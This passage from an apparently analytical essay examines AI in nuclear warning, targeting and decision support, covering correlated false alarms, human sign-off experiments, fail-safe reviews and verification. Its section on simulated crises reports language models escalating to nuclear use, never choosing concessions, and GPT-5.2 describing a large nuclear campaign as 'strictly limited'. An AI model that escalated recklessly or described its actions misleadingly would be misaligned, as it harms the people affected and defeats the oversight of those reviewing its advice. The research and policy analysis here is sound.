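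AI now has an established role in conventional targeting. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, and Agahi writes that it made targeting much faster in the 2026 war. Agahi also warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, citing the 28 February strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike illustrates how much harm unchecked targeting intelligence can do, though it does not establish that AI chose the school. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software agents that could speed up targeting further.

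An imagery model's output could also reach nuclear planners. Suppose a model searches satellite images for vehicles that a conventional air campaign might attack, and mistakes three logging trucks in a forest for mobile missile launchers. An analyst with 200 images to review that day agrees and enters three launchers into a target database under their own name.

A week later, nuclear planners search the database for mobile launchers. They find an entry that gives a location, a date and an analyst's name but doesn't mention an AI model. If the president then asked for an option against those launchers, the trucks could be on the target list. Saltini and colleagues describe intelligence databases as one of the foundations of adaptive targeting, the continual revision of nuclear targets as new information arrives.

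In this case, human sign-off made the problem worse. The analyst gave the approval for a conventional campaign, in which a mistake would waste a bomb or kill the drivers. The analyst's name also replaced the record of the model's involvement, so the nuclear planners had less reason to recheck the image. A rule that requires people to approve AI output therefore also needs to require a record that AI produced it.

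Even accurate identification could be dangerous. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find a country's mobile launchers and submarines, that country might doubt it could retaliate after an attack and be tempted to strike first. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI risks makes a similar point. A Russian officer who learned that American software was tracking launchers could not tell whether it was preparing targets for conventional or nuclear strikes.

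### Why a shared AI component matters

Presidents have always depended on analysts they never meet, and Shanahan concedes that some of AI's incremental effects may not differ much from what came before. No unlabelled AI output is publicly known to have misled a nuclear commander, and the traces above are plausible but invented.

The best reason to expect AI to make a difference is that many organisations can use the same model. Two analysts who look at the same picture may make different mistakes, but two copies of a model will usually make the same one, which will then appear to come from two sources.

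Missile warning normally relies on two independent types of sensor. But the first confidence report comes before ground radars can detect missiles from Russia, so the second source at that point might be another satellite. If the same software processes both satellites' data, the two sources are only partly independent.

Suppose two warning channels each give a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 assessments. If the channels are independent, both give a false alarm on the same assessment 1 time in 1,000,000 (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

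Now suppose that engineers install the same AI component in both channels. It causes 5% of each channel's false alarms, and each of its mistakes misleads both channels at once. In a million assessments, each channel still gives 1,000 false alarms, so the AI causes 50 joint false alarms. The other 950 in each channel, caused by other faults, coincide only by chance, at a rate of 0.00095 × 0.00095, or about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 joint false alarms, 51 times as many as before.

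| Arrangement | Joint false alarms per million assessments |
|---|---|
| Two independent channels | 1 |
| Shared AI causes 0.1% of each channel's false alarms | 2 |
| Shared AI causes 1% | 11 |
| Shared AI causes 5% | 51 |
| Shared AI causes 5%, but each channel gives half as many false alarms overall | 25 |

Engineers who tested each channel separately would not notice the change, since each would still be wrong 1 time in 1,000. Operators might not notice either. If each routine conference call counts as one assessment, then at the 1979 rate of 1,544 calls a year, they could expect a joint false alarm about every 650 years with independent channels and about every 13 years with the shared component.

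The table also shows why better software might not compensate. With a 5% shared cause, joint false alarms would still be 25 times as common as they were without AI, even if AI halved the false alarms in each channel. To restore the original rate of 1 in a million, each channel's false alarms would have to fall to about one-fiftieth of their original rate.

The 5% figure is an assumption. It would be too high if the component processed infrared images in one channel and radar echoes in the other, because an error in processing one would seldom affect the other. It would be far too low if a single AI system merged both feeds and produced the only assessment officers saw, because almost all of its false alarms would then affect both channels.

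The calculation also matters for the limit on accidental launches that Saltini and Pan proposed, because analysts can multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards only if the failures are unrelated. Safeguards that appear separate can fail together if they share a model. Saltini and Pan recommend layers of protection that are highly unlikely to fail simultaneously, but note that civil nuclear regulators who relied on redundancy alone found it suboptimal.

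### The military case for integration

Officers have good reasons to share systems between nuclear and conventional forces. A satellite that watches for one kind of missile can watch for others at little extra cost. In a war, conventional commanders also need to know where nuclear forces are operating, and nuclear commanders need to know what conventional forces have already destroyed. Saltini and colleagues report that STRATCOM sees AI as a way to integrate nuclear and conventional forces more tightly.

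Sharing can also prevent false alarms. Agahi notes that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context, which AI may lack. In the Guam example, a warning officer who saw only nuclear warning data would have no explanation for the hot debris falling over the Pacific, but would understand it if they could also see the conventional battle.

A larger shared network might also reduce the danger that Acton describes. Losing one satellite is alarming when nuclear warning depends on a handful of them. If warning could draw on a hundred, an enemy could destroy several without blinding the United States, and American leaders would feel less pressure to act quickly. This is a strong argument for sharing sensors, but it does not require every sensor's data to go through the same AI.

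### Separate systems

The most thorough remedy would be to give nuclear forces their own satellites, networks and databases. The output of a missile-defence program could then not enter nuclear warning automatically. If other governments knew which satellites served nuclear forces, they could also attack the conventional ones in a war without appearing to prepare a nuclear strike. Acton, Li and Zhao wrote in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018) that new technology was making nuclear escalation more likely in a war between great powers, so reducing that risk would be a considerable benefit.

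Separate satellites for nuclear and conventional missions would be expensive. In December 2025 the Space Force awarded contracts worth $3.5 billion for 72 missile warning and tracking satellites, or about $49 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A second set of the same size would presumably cost a similar amount, excluding operating costs. If the Pentagon instead divided its existing satellites between the two missions, both would have worse coverage and their sensors would be easier to blind.

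People would also keep talking to one another. A STRATCOM officer who heard about warheads leaving storage would want to know more, whichever network carried the report. Separate equipment would do little to prevent the circular reporting in the Russian example.

A cheaper option is to share the satellites but separate the processing. Two programs, written by different teams and trained on different data, would process the same raw data, and one would be reserved for nuclear warning. The military would pay to develop, test and maintain both, and it has just spent years on one replacement. The Space Force accepted the second delivery of its new missile-warning processing system in September 2025 (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). A second program would not correct a fault in the satellite itself, but it would remove much of the shared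 cause in the calculation above.

### Source labels and disclosure

Labels would cost much less than new satellites. Each track, image or sentence would carry a record of the AI that helped produce it, and computers would copy the record whenever someone reused the information. The NORAD officer in the Guam example would see the 25% score, and the planners in the database example would see that a model had found the launchers and an analyst had agreed.

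Most of the cost would come from old equipment and the number of organisations involved. Engineers would have to add a field for the label to every format that carries the information, including allies' formats. If one system dropped the field, the systems after it would not receive the label. Some labels would also be sensitive, because the name of a model and its sensor might reveal a secret capability. Agencies could replace such details with a code, though this would give readers less information.

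Labels may also become too common to be useful. If AI translates, sorts or corrects nearly every document, nearly all of them will carry the same warning and officers will stop reading it. Labels would have to show whether AI found a document, interpreted an image or wrote the conclusion. They would also have to show when two reports shared a source, which officers most need to know when the reports agree.

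The Pentagon already struggles with classification markings on secret documents, a much older kind of label. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the department will try using AI to manage classification and cites a memo in which outdated procedures were blamed for "dysfunction". If officials later also used AI to label AI output, a faulty model might mislabel its own work.

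The disclosure rule Shanahan wants is narrower, because it covers only generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. It would be the easiest remedy to introduce, since it needs only an order and a line on a form. The rule would cover the false sentence about Russian warheads if the officer who copied it knew the sentence would contribute to such an assessment.

The officer probably would not know, because the sentence began in a report on a conventional war whose writers were not developing nuclear options. Shanahan himself warns that generative AI used for other purposes can shape broader assessments that later reach nuclear planners without attribution. To cover those cases, the rule would have to apply to all military intelligence that nuclear planners might use, which would greatly increase the paperwork.

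The rule also leaves a gap by covering only generative AI. A program that recognises launchers in an image or classifies a missile track is not normally generative, so the rule would not require disclosure in either the Maven or the Guam example. It would work better if it covered any AI that had identified, interpreted or summarised the evidence. It would still depend on staff being honest, and those who expected readers to distrust AI would have a reason not to mention it.

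Disclosure is useful only if someone has time to act on it. Shanahan notes that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Long disclosures would add to that information. For missile warning, a short mark beside the confidence rating would be more practical than a statement. For planning, staff could study the details in advance. Shanahan also wants them to map the ways AI could influence nuclear decisions at that stage.

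### One warning channel without AI

The military could also keep one warning channel free of AI. Its software would use fixed rules that engineers could inspect, and it would take data directly from the sensors. If one of the two channels in the calculation had no AI, the shared component could not cause errors in both, and joint false alarms would fall from 51 in a million to about 1. Even if the rule-based software were twice as prone to false alarms, the figure would be 2 in a million.

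Adding a third, AI-free channel would reduce joint false alarms more. If it also gave a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, independently of the other two, and officers reported high confidence only when all three agreed, joint false alarms would fall from 51 per million to 51 per billion.

Requiring both channels to agree makes it more likely that officers will miss a real attack. If each channel failed to detect an attack 1 time in 100, at least one of them would fail about 2 times in 100. The AI-free channel might also be worse at detecting new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight, and an enemy that learned this would have a reason to use them. Officers would therefore need a rule for disagreements. When only the AI channel detected an attack, they could report it to the president with medium confidence and explain that the other channel showed nothing.

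Ground radar would be the easiest channel to keep free of AI, but its data would come too late for the first confidence report, so the AI-free channel would have to include a satellite feed. The channel would also need its own display.

This would be inexpensive compared with a second fleet of satellites, because the older software and the direct feeds already exist. The Pentagon would have to maintain that software after newer programs replaced it elsewhere, and keep enough people who understood it. Crews would also have to practise with the older software regularly, because an officer who had used only the AI display for five years would be poorly prepared to judge a faint infrared signal without AI in three minutes.

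## How well human sign-off works in experiments

A warning channel without AI helps only if officers are willing to believe it when the AI disagrees. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who find a human in the loop reassuring are imagining someone like Petrov. To test whether other people would do as well, researchers have begun measuring how often people accept bad advice from a machine, though in much simpler tasks than missile warning. Other researchers have put AI models in charge of simulated nuclear crises, which gives some idea of the advice that people might have to judge.

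### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

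Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A short introduction to AI might therefore make officers trust its advice more without making them better at judging it.

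People also relied on the AI more when they were less able to judge for themselves. They changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right. In missile warning, officers would most want an AI's help with the signals they found hardest to interpret, but they would also be worst at noticing its mistakes on those signals.

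### West Point cadets

Changing an answer can be right, since the advice was sometimes correct. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked separately at good and bad advice. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

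The comparison used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), and civilians did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and background in AI, cadets followed the AI about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and civilians about 18%.

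Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. In missile warning, rejecting correct advice could mean dismissing a real attack. The figure is probably inflated, though, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The paper says it covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted that answer, but if 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number analysed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and kept that answer would count as having resisted an error, so the 92% may also be too high.

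Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study cannot establish that, because the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, knew more about AI and were better at the task. In practice they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52%, little better than guessing. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% of the time after advice from a less-tested one, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A label on AI output might therefore be more useful to trained officers if it included details of the system's testing as well as its name.

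Two features of the experiment probably made sign-off look better than it would be in a warning centre. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had a view to defend. The AI was also wrong about half the time, which gave them reason to doubt it, whereas a warning system that the military was willing to use would almost always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved a long run of correct assessments may therefore check the next one less carefully.

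The experiment also could not measure how often an AI's failure to flag a threat leads people to overlook it. This matters if officers stop watching the direct feeds and wait for an alert.

Military accidents have involved both too much trust in machines and too little. Horowitz and Kahn write that in 2003, two failures of the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to three deaths, partly because crews routinely relied on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

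### How many false warnings get through

The reviewer's accuracy strongly affects how many false warnings pass. Suppose an AI system gives a false warning in 1 of every 1,000 assessments. If the reviewer rejects 90% of them, 1 in 10,000 assessments produces a false warning that passes (1/1,000 × 0.1). If the reviewer rejects only 30%, 7 in 10,000 do (1/1,000 × 0.7).

The table converts these rates into waiting times, assuming 1,544 assessments a year, as in 1979. The rates for cadets and civilians come from the aircraft test, so they are only a rough guide to what warning officers would do.

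| Share of false warnings that the reviewer rejects | False warnings passed per 10,000 assessments | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 months |
| 30% | 7 | 11 months |
| 82% (civilians) | 1.8 | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1 | 6.5 years |
| 92% (cadets) | 0.8 | 8 years |

A false warning that passed review would not necessarily lead to a launch, because the president and other officers could still doubt it. But a reviewer who rejects only 30% of false warnings adds little protection, and would still satisfy a rule that required human sign-off.

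A reviewer could reject 100% of false warnings by rejecting every warning, so the rate at which they accept real ones matters just as much. To do well on both, they need evidence that looks different when the warning is false. Suppose the AI's message reads "high confidence, five missiles, 29 minutes to impact" whether the missiles are real or sunlight has set off the sensor. A reviewer who sees only this message can't tell the two cases apart, so if they reject 90% of such messages when the missiles are imaginary, they will also reject 90% when the missiles are real.

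Reviewers could still use general knowledge, as Petrov did, and consider how rare nuclear attacks are. If one occurred every century, the AI in this example would give about 154 false warnings for each real attack (1,544 × 100 ÷ 1,000). At those odds, a reviewer should doubt almost any warning in peacetime. But a reviewer who relied only on the odds would also dismiss the real attack, and the odds would be different in a war. The direct satellite feed is much more useful because it can distinguish some false warnings from real ones.

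A president would face the same problem if their only information came from screens driven by GPT, OpenAI's language model. Lin (2025) raises this possibility in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a Pugwash meeting on nuclear risks.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A reviewer might also have to judge an AI's recommendations, which are harder to check than its reports. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne tested three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a longer, more complicated game.

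The models played leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move of its own and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

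Each model therefore took a side 14 times. The table shows how often it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When they de-escalated, they only became less violent.

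GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before the deadline. It described the attack as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". A reviewer who read only that description might have thought the plan fairly cautious.

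Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain some of the change. Even so, testers who tried an advisory system only in unhurried exercises could easily misjudge how it would behave under launch on warning, which imposes a deadline of a few minutes.

Critics have questioned how much of the violence the models chose. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on the random accidents in the game. When a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both in GPT-5.2's row of the table. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The post also notes that aggressive play tended to win and that even the most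 aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves.

These criticisms weaken the figures for all-out war much more than the finding about deadlines. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a "final nuclear warning" in one of its two accidental wars and the large nuclear campaign in the other. But the rewards for aggression make it hard to know whether the models were reckless or playing the game well. People might also have escalated under the same rules, but Payne's games had no human players for comparison.

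In a 2024 study that Payne summarises, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was presented. They also failed to distinguish meaningfully between kinds of opponent. That last finding may be out of date, since the models in Payne's games described their rivals' habits quite accurately. The models in both studies are older than those their makers now offer, which might behave better or worse.

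Neither study tested people who used a model as an adviser. The studies give reason to expect some bad recommendations, but they do not estimate how many a person would reject.

### Overload, speed and the choice of options

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026, Slovic and Lin argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or makes a mistake. They begin with "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. A president may understand that a strike would kill two million people but not feel that this is much worse than 100,000 deaths.

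In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American soldiers. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6% of those told that it would kill two million.

The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but 40% now supported one strike or the other, apparently because 100,000 deaths seemed moderate compared with two million.

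This result matters for software that drafts strike options, such as the tools General Cotton wanted. Even if a planner confirmed that every target and casualty estimate was correct, the president might be more willing to use a nuclear weapon because the list included a much worse alternative. Sign-off on each option would not prevent this, because the effect comes from the list as a whole.

AI would add pressure by producing warnings, images and reports faster than people could absorb them. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes the movement as a possible sign of preparation. That interpretation may be wrong. If the official then raised the alert level and the other country's AI reported the change within minutes, officials there might make the same kind of mistake. Each side would have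 less time to find out what the other was doing.

Overload could also weaken sign-off directly. Suppose an officer can properly check 20 reports an hour and rejects 90% of the false ones. If 60 reports arrive in an hour and the officer approves the other 40 without checking, the officer rejects only 30% of the false reports, assuming they are spread evenly. The military could hire more officers, but all their reports would still have to reach one president.

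### A ban on AI advice about launching

Governments could respond by forbidding AI to advise on whether to launch nuclear weapons, even under human oversight. The ban would cover software that recommended a strike or ranked the president's options, but not software that detected missiles or calculated where they would land. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that leaders could declare their intent not to use AI in nuclear launch decisions. Taken literally, that wording would rule out advice as well as automatic launch.

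The best argument for such a ban is that nobody can check the advice in time. An officer can compare a missile track with a direct satellite feed, but no sensor can show whether retaliation would be wise. A president with about seven minutes to decide could not test a recommendation's assumptions and might find the advice hard to ignore. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous proposals came early in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. Software is fast, so an AI recommendation would probably be among the first ideas in the discussion.

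The same commentary doubts that leaders would follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. Simulations like Payne's assume a leader who consults AI or has already handed over the decision, and the commentary considers both politically very unlikely. It adds that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". If the commentary is right, a ban would prohibit something leaders would not do anyway.

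But a president could receive an AI's advice without consulting one. The STRATCOM commander could recommend an option that software had ranked first without mentioning the software, and a president who distrusted AI might still trust the commander. The poll also asked about the public's general views, which are weak evidence of what a president would do during an apparent missile attack.

Another objection to a ban is that AI might sometimes advise restraint. The LessWrong post describes hypothetical AI systems that could question or veto a human decision to escalate but could not start or escalate a conflict themselves. A ban could allow for this by letting software raise doubts about a strike but not recommend one. However, software that wrongly cast doubt on a real attack could delay the president's response or weaken deterrence.

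The boundary would also be hard to enforce. Software that displays one option in large type and the rest on a second page is effectively recommending the first. A high confidence rating also puts pressure on the president, even if the software displays nothing about retaliation. A ban on advice would therefore have to cover how software ranks and presents options, and lawmakers would still need to write separate rules for missile warning.

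The case for a ban is strongest during an apparent attack, when the president already has prepared options and human advisers, and weaker for peacetime planning.

### Trained people with good tools

Defenders of AI decision support can reply that unaided people also make mistakes, and that trained people with good tools may make fewer. Suppose officers working alone wrongly report an attack in 1 of every 100 difficult cases, and an AI does so in 1 of every 1,000. If a reviewer rejects only 30% of the AI's false reports, 7 remain in every 10,000 cases, about one-fourteenth of the officers' rate.

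The cadets resisted most bad advice, which supports part of this reply. In the larger survey, too, people who had done badly during practice used the AI better if they knew more about the technology. Their accuracy was about 50% if they had little background in AI and nearly 70% if they had a lot. But neither experiment could show how much a good AI improves decisions, because the researchers set the AI's advice to be wrong half the time.

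The design of the tool matters as well as the training. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that people are less prone to automation bias when a system encourages them to check its output independently, and that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. For example, a warning system could require officers to enter their own confidence rating from the direct feed before it displayed the AI's. That would follow the same order as the aircraft test, but it would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save. One of Lin's (2025) five principles for nuclear weapons is to use AI to strengthen human oversight. Software that flagged disagreements between sensors would fit that principle.

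The reply holds only if the AI is as accurate in a crisis as it was in testing. Chatham House identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. If the AI's error rate in the example rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 during a war, the reviewer who rejected 30% of its errors would let through 14 in 1,000. That is worse than the 10 in 1,000 for officers working alone, and people might not notice the change until the war had begun.

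### From the laboratory to a real crisis

Warning officers would have about three minutes, compared with ten seconds for the people in these experiments, as well as colleagues to consult and years of practice. The cadets were mostly in their early twenties and volunteered for a short survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Experienced officers might do considerably better, although Kahn and colleagues think some groups in the military could be more prone to automation bias.

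Real sign-off would also be harder in other ways. Participants in the aircraft test did not fear for their families or have to consider that rejecting a warning might leave their country defenceless. They also expected some of the advice to be wrong, whereas an officer might go years without seeing a serious error. Like the surveys on automated nuclear threats, the experiments can show that a factor such as training is associated with better judgement, but not how large the difference would be in a nuclear crisis.

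The simulated crises are further from reality. A leader in Payne's games had no cabinet, allies or generals who might refuse to cooperate, and the models received information only as text. A military that wanted to use an AI adviser would have to test it with the people who would receive its advice.

Armed forces could get better evidence by testing their own crews. In training exercises, on equipment with no connection to the live warning system, they could mix a few false AI warnings with many correct ones and compare crews who saw the direct feeds with crews who did not. The tests would take a long time, because if 1 in 50 practice warnings were false, crews would have to assess 1,500 to encounter 30 false ones. Even if they rejected 27 of the 30, the true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%.

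## Checking compliance through fail-safe reviews and verification

Crew tests would measure how well officers judge AI warnings, but they would not detect an AI system that someone had connected to the warning channel without permission. For example, a contractor might add a language model to planning software in a routine update without anyone at STRATCOM noticing. To check whether its forces follow its rules, a government needs reviewers who can examine the whole nuclear system and do not work for the organisations that run it. Rival governments would find compliance much harder to check because they can examine almost none of that system.

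### The US fail-safe review

A fail-safe review is a systematic study of how someone could use a nuclear weapon by mistake or without authority, and of how to prevent it. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term to a 1958 Air Force memorandum about bombers that would take off on alert but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so a broken radio would stop an attack. In Perimeter, by contrast, a loss of communications was one of the conditions for launching.

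The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive fail-safe reviews. The first ran from 1990 to 1992. Senator Sam Nunn had urged the government to hold it, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, to lead it. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, writes that the review produced more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. Berghofer could connect only one of them to a known change, the Navy's addition of coded control devices to its submarines' Trident missiles in the late 1990s.

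Congress ordered the second review in section 1644 of the FY2022 NDAA, which required an "independent review of the safety, security, and reliability of covered nuclear systems" modeled on the first. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review specified that the review would cover nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that detect and assess attacks. That scope is broad enough to include the confidence rating that warning teams give at minute four of Blair's timetable, but it would not clearly include an intelligence database that conventional and nuclear planners share.

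It is unclear whether the reviewers examined AI. Congress justified the review by citing new threats in "the cyber, space, and information warfare domains", and passed the law in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigned for the review, mentions cyber risks but not AI in its fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review*. Still, the reviewers were asked whether NC3 was reliable, so it would have been hard for them to ignore an AI model they found in it.

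The government appears to have published none of the findings. Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that the Trump administration had said nothing about the review, and assumed that nobody had briefed Congress. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress was briefed. The Initiative is probably right, since it worked with Congress on the mandate and Berghofer was only making an assumption.

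A secret review can still help the government that orders it. The reviewers need security clearances and independence, and Berghofer describes both American teams as semi-independent outsiders with access to classified information. This review could not have established whether the Pentagon was obeying section 1638, which Congress passed only in December 2024, but the reviewers could have checked compliance with the earlier promise to keep a human in the loop.

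A more general weakness is that reviews are infrequent. The two American reviews were three decades apart. If engineers updated a piece of warning software every three months, it would go through 120 versions in that time, and reviewers would have seen one of them.

### The case for AI-informed reviews

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is too narrow a goal, because AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, and so can shape how leaders interpret a warning. It is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI leaves them so little time to decide that they need AI to keep up.

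Williams also thinks AI undermines assumptions behind earlier safety reviews: that systems behaved largely as their designers intended, that human judgement was central, and that engineers could test new technology adequately. Companies develop most AI, and their staff generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

An independent committee could establish where the military had installed AI and what each system was connected to, which is most of what a government needs to know to check compliance with a prohibition or a firewall. But if nobody can test AI adequately, the committee could not certify that a model would behave well in a nuclear crisis.

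Reviewers could begin with the outputs that matter most, such as the confidence rating and the strike options in the black book, and trace each input back to its source. This would reveal more than asking every office to list its AI, because the misidentified track in the Guam example came from a missile-defence program that no nuclear office would have listed. Reviewers could also put a harmless, specially marked report into an intelligence network during an exercise and see where it ended up.

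Reviewing NC3 itself would be a large but manageable job. If a team needed two weeks for each of the roughly 250 systems, ten teams could finish in 50 weeks. Tracing every conventional sensor and database that feeds those systems would take far longer. The teams would also need people who understand both AI and nuclear operations, and many AI experts work for companies that sell to the Pentagon. Congress could bar them from reviewing their employers' products, but the reviews would then lose some of the people who know those products best.

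Other countries could run their own reviews without negotiating with anyone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes workshops since 2023 with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. In February 2026 the Initiative and its partners, including the Grandview Institution in China, issued a joint statement. The European Leadership Network's *Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon*, as the statement is titled, warns that AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use. A former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former chief of Pakistan's army signed it.

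Russia is the most important gap. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, helped organize a similar statement in 2023, but the 2026 statement has no Russian co-convener. The later statement called for the five nuclear-weapon states to endorse fail-safe measures jointly around the NPT review conference, but the conference ended without an agreed outcome.

France offers a model for saying more in public. Its defence code describes how it separates the people who secure nuclear weapons from those who would carry out an order to use them, and the government reports to parliament on these controls. It last updated them substantially in 2024, because of new threats to information systems. In Britain, Berghofer found only one recent parliamentary discussion of the subject, a question from a former defence secretary in 2023. A government could follow the French example, without helping an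 attacker much, by publishing the date of its latest review, whether the reviewers looked for AI, and how many of their recommendations it had accepted.

### Why rivals cannot readily inspect software

Arms control inspectors have traditionally checked things that are big and hard to move. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and confirm how many warheads a particular missile carried. Software is much harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI risks warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons.

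Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to verification. Warning and planning software contains information about what a country's sensors can detect and which targets it has chosen, so a government would not let foreign inspectors read it. Even with access, inspectors might not learn what an AI model would do, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code.

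Software is also easy to copy and replace. A government could show inspectors a warning computer without AI in the morning and install an AI model that evening. Inspectors could record the software's digital fingerprint, a short number that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is altered. But they would have to return to check it, and every legitimate update would change it too. A matching fingerprint also would not reveal a second computer in another room.

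Inspection could even make nuclear war more likely, and the danger grows as inspections become more thorough. An inspector who found a flaw in the other side's command network would also have found a way to attack it, and in Schneider's war games, many players who had such an exploit used it.

### What a government could show

Verifying a ban on AI means confirming that AI is absent, but no inspection can cover every computer a government owns. The government can therefore only offer evidence that its forces are organised as if they obeyed the ban. A firewall, however, is a physical arrangement in a known place, so a government can at least show it to visitors.

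| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What the government tells its own forces to do | Whether secret orders differ |
| Training | That crews practise deciding without AI | Whether they would do so in a crisis |
| Exercises with foreign observers | That people make the decisions in that exercise | Whether the real system works the same way |
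| Physical one-way link | That data cannot flow back along that connection | Whether another connection exists |
| Demonstrated sign-off procedure | That a message stops without an officer's signature | Whether the real gate has a bypass |

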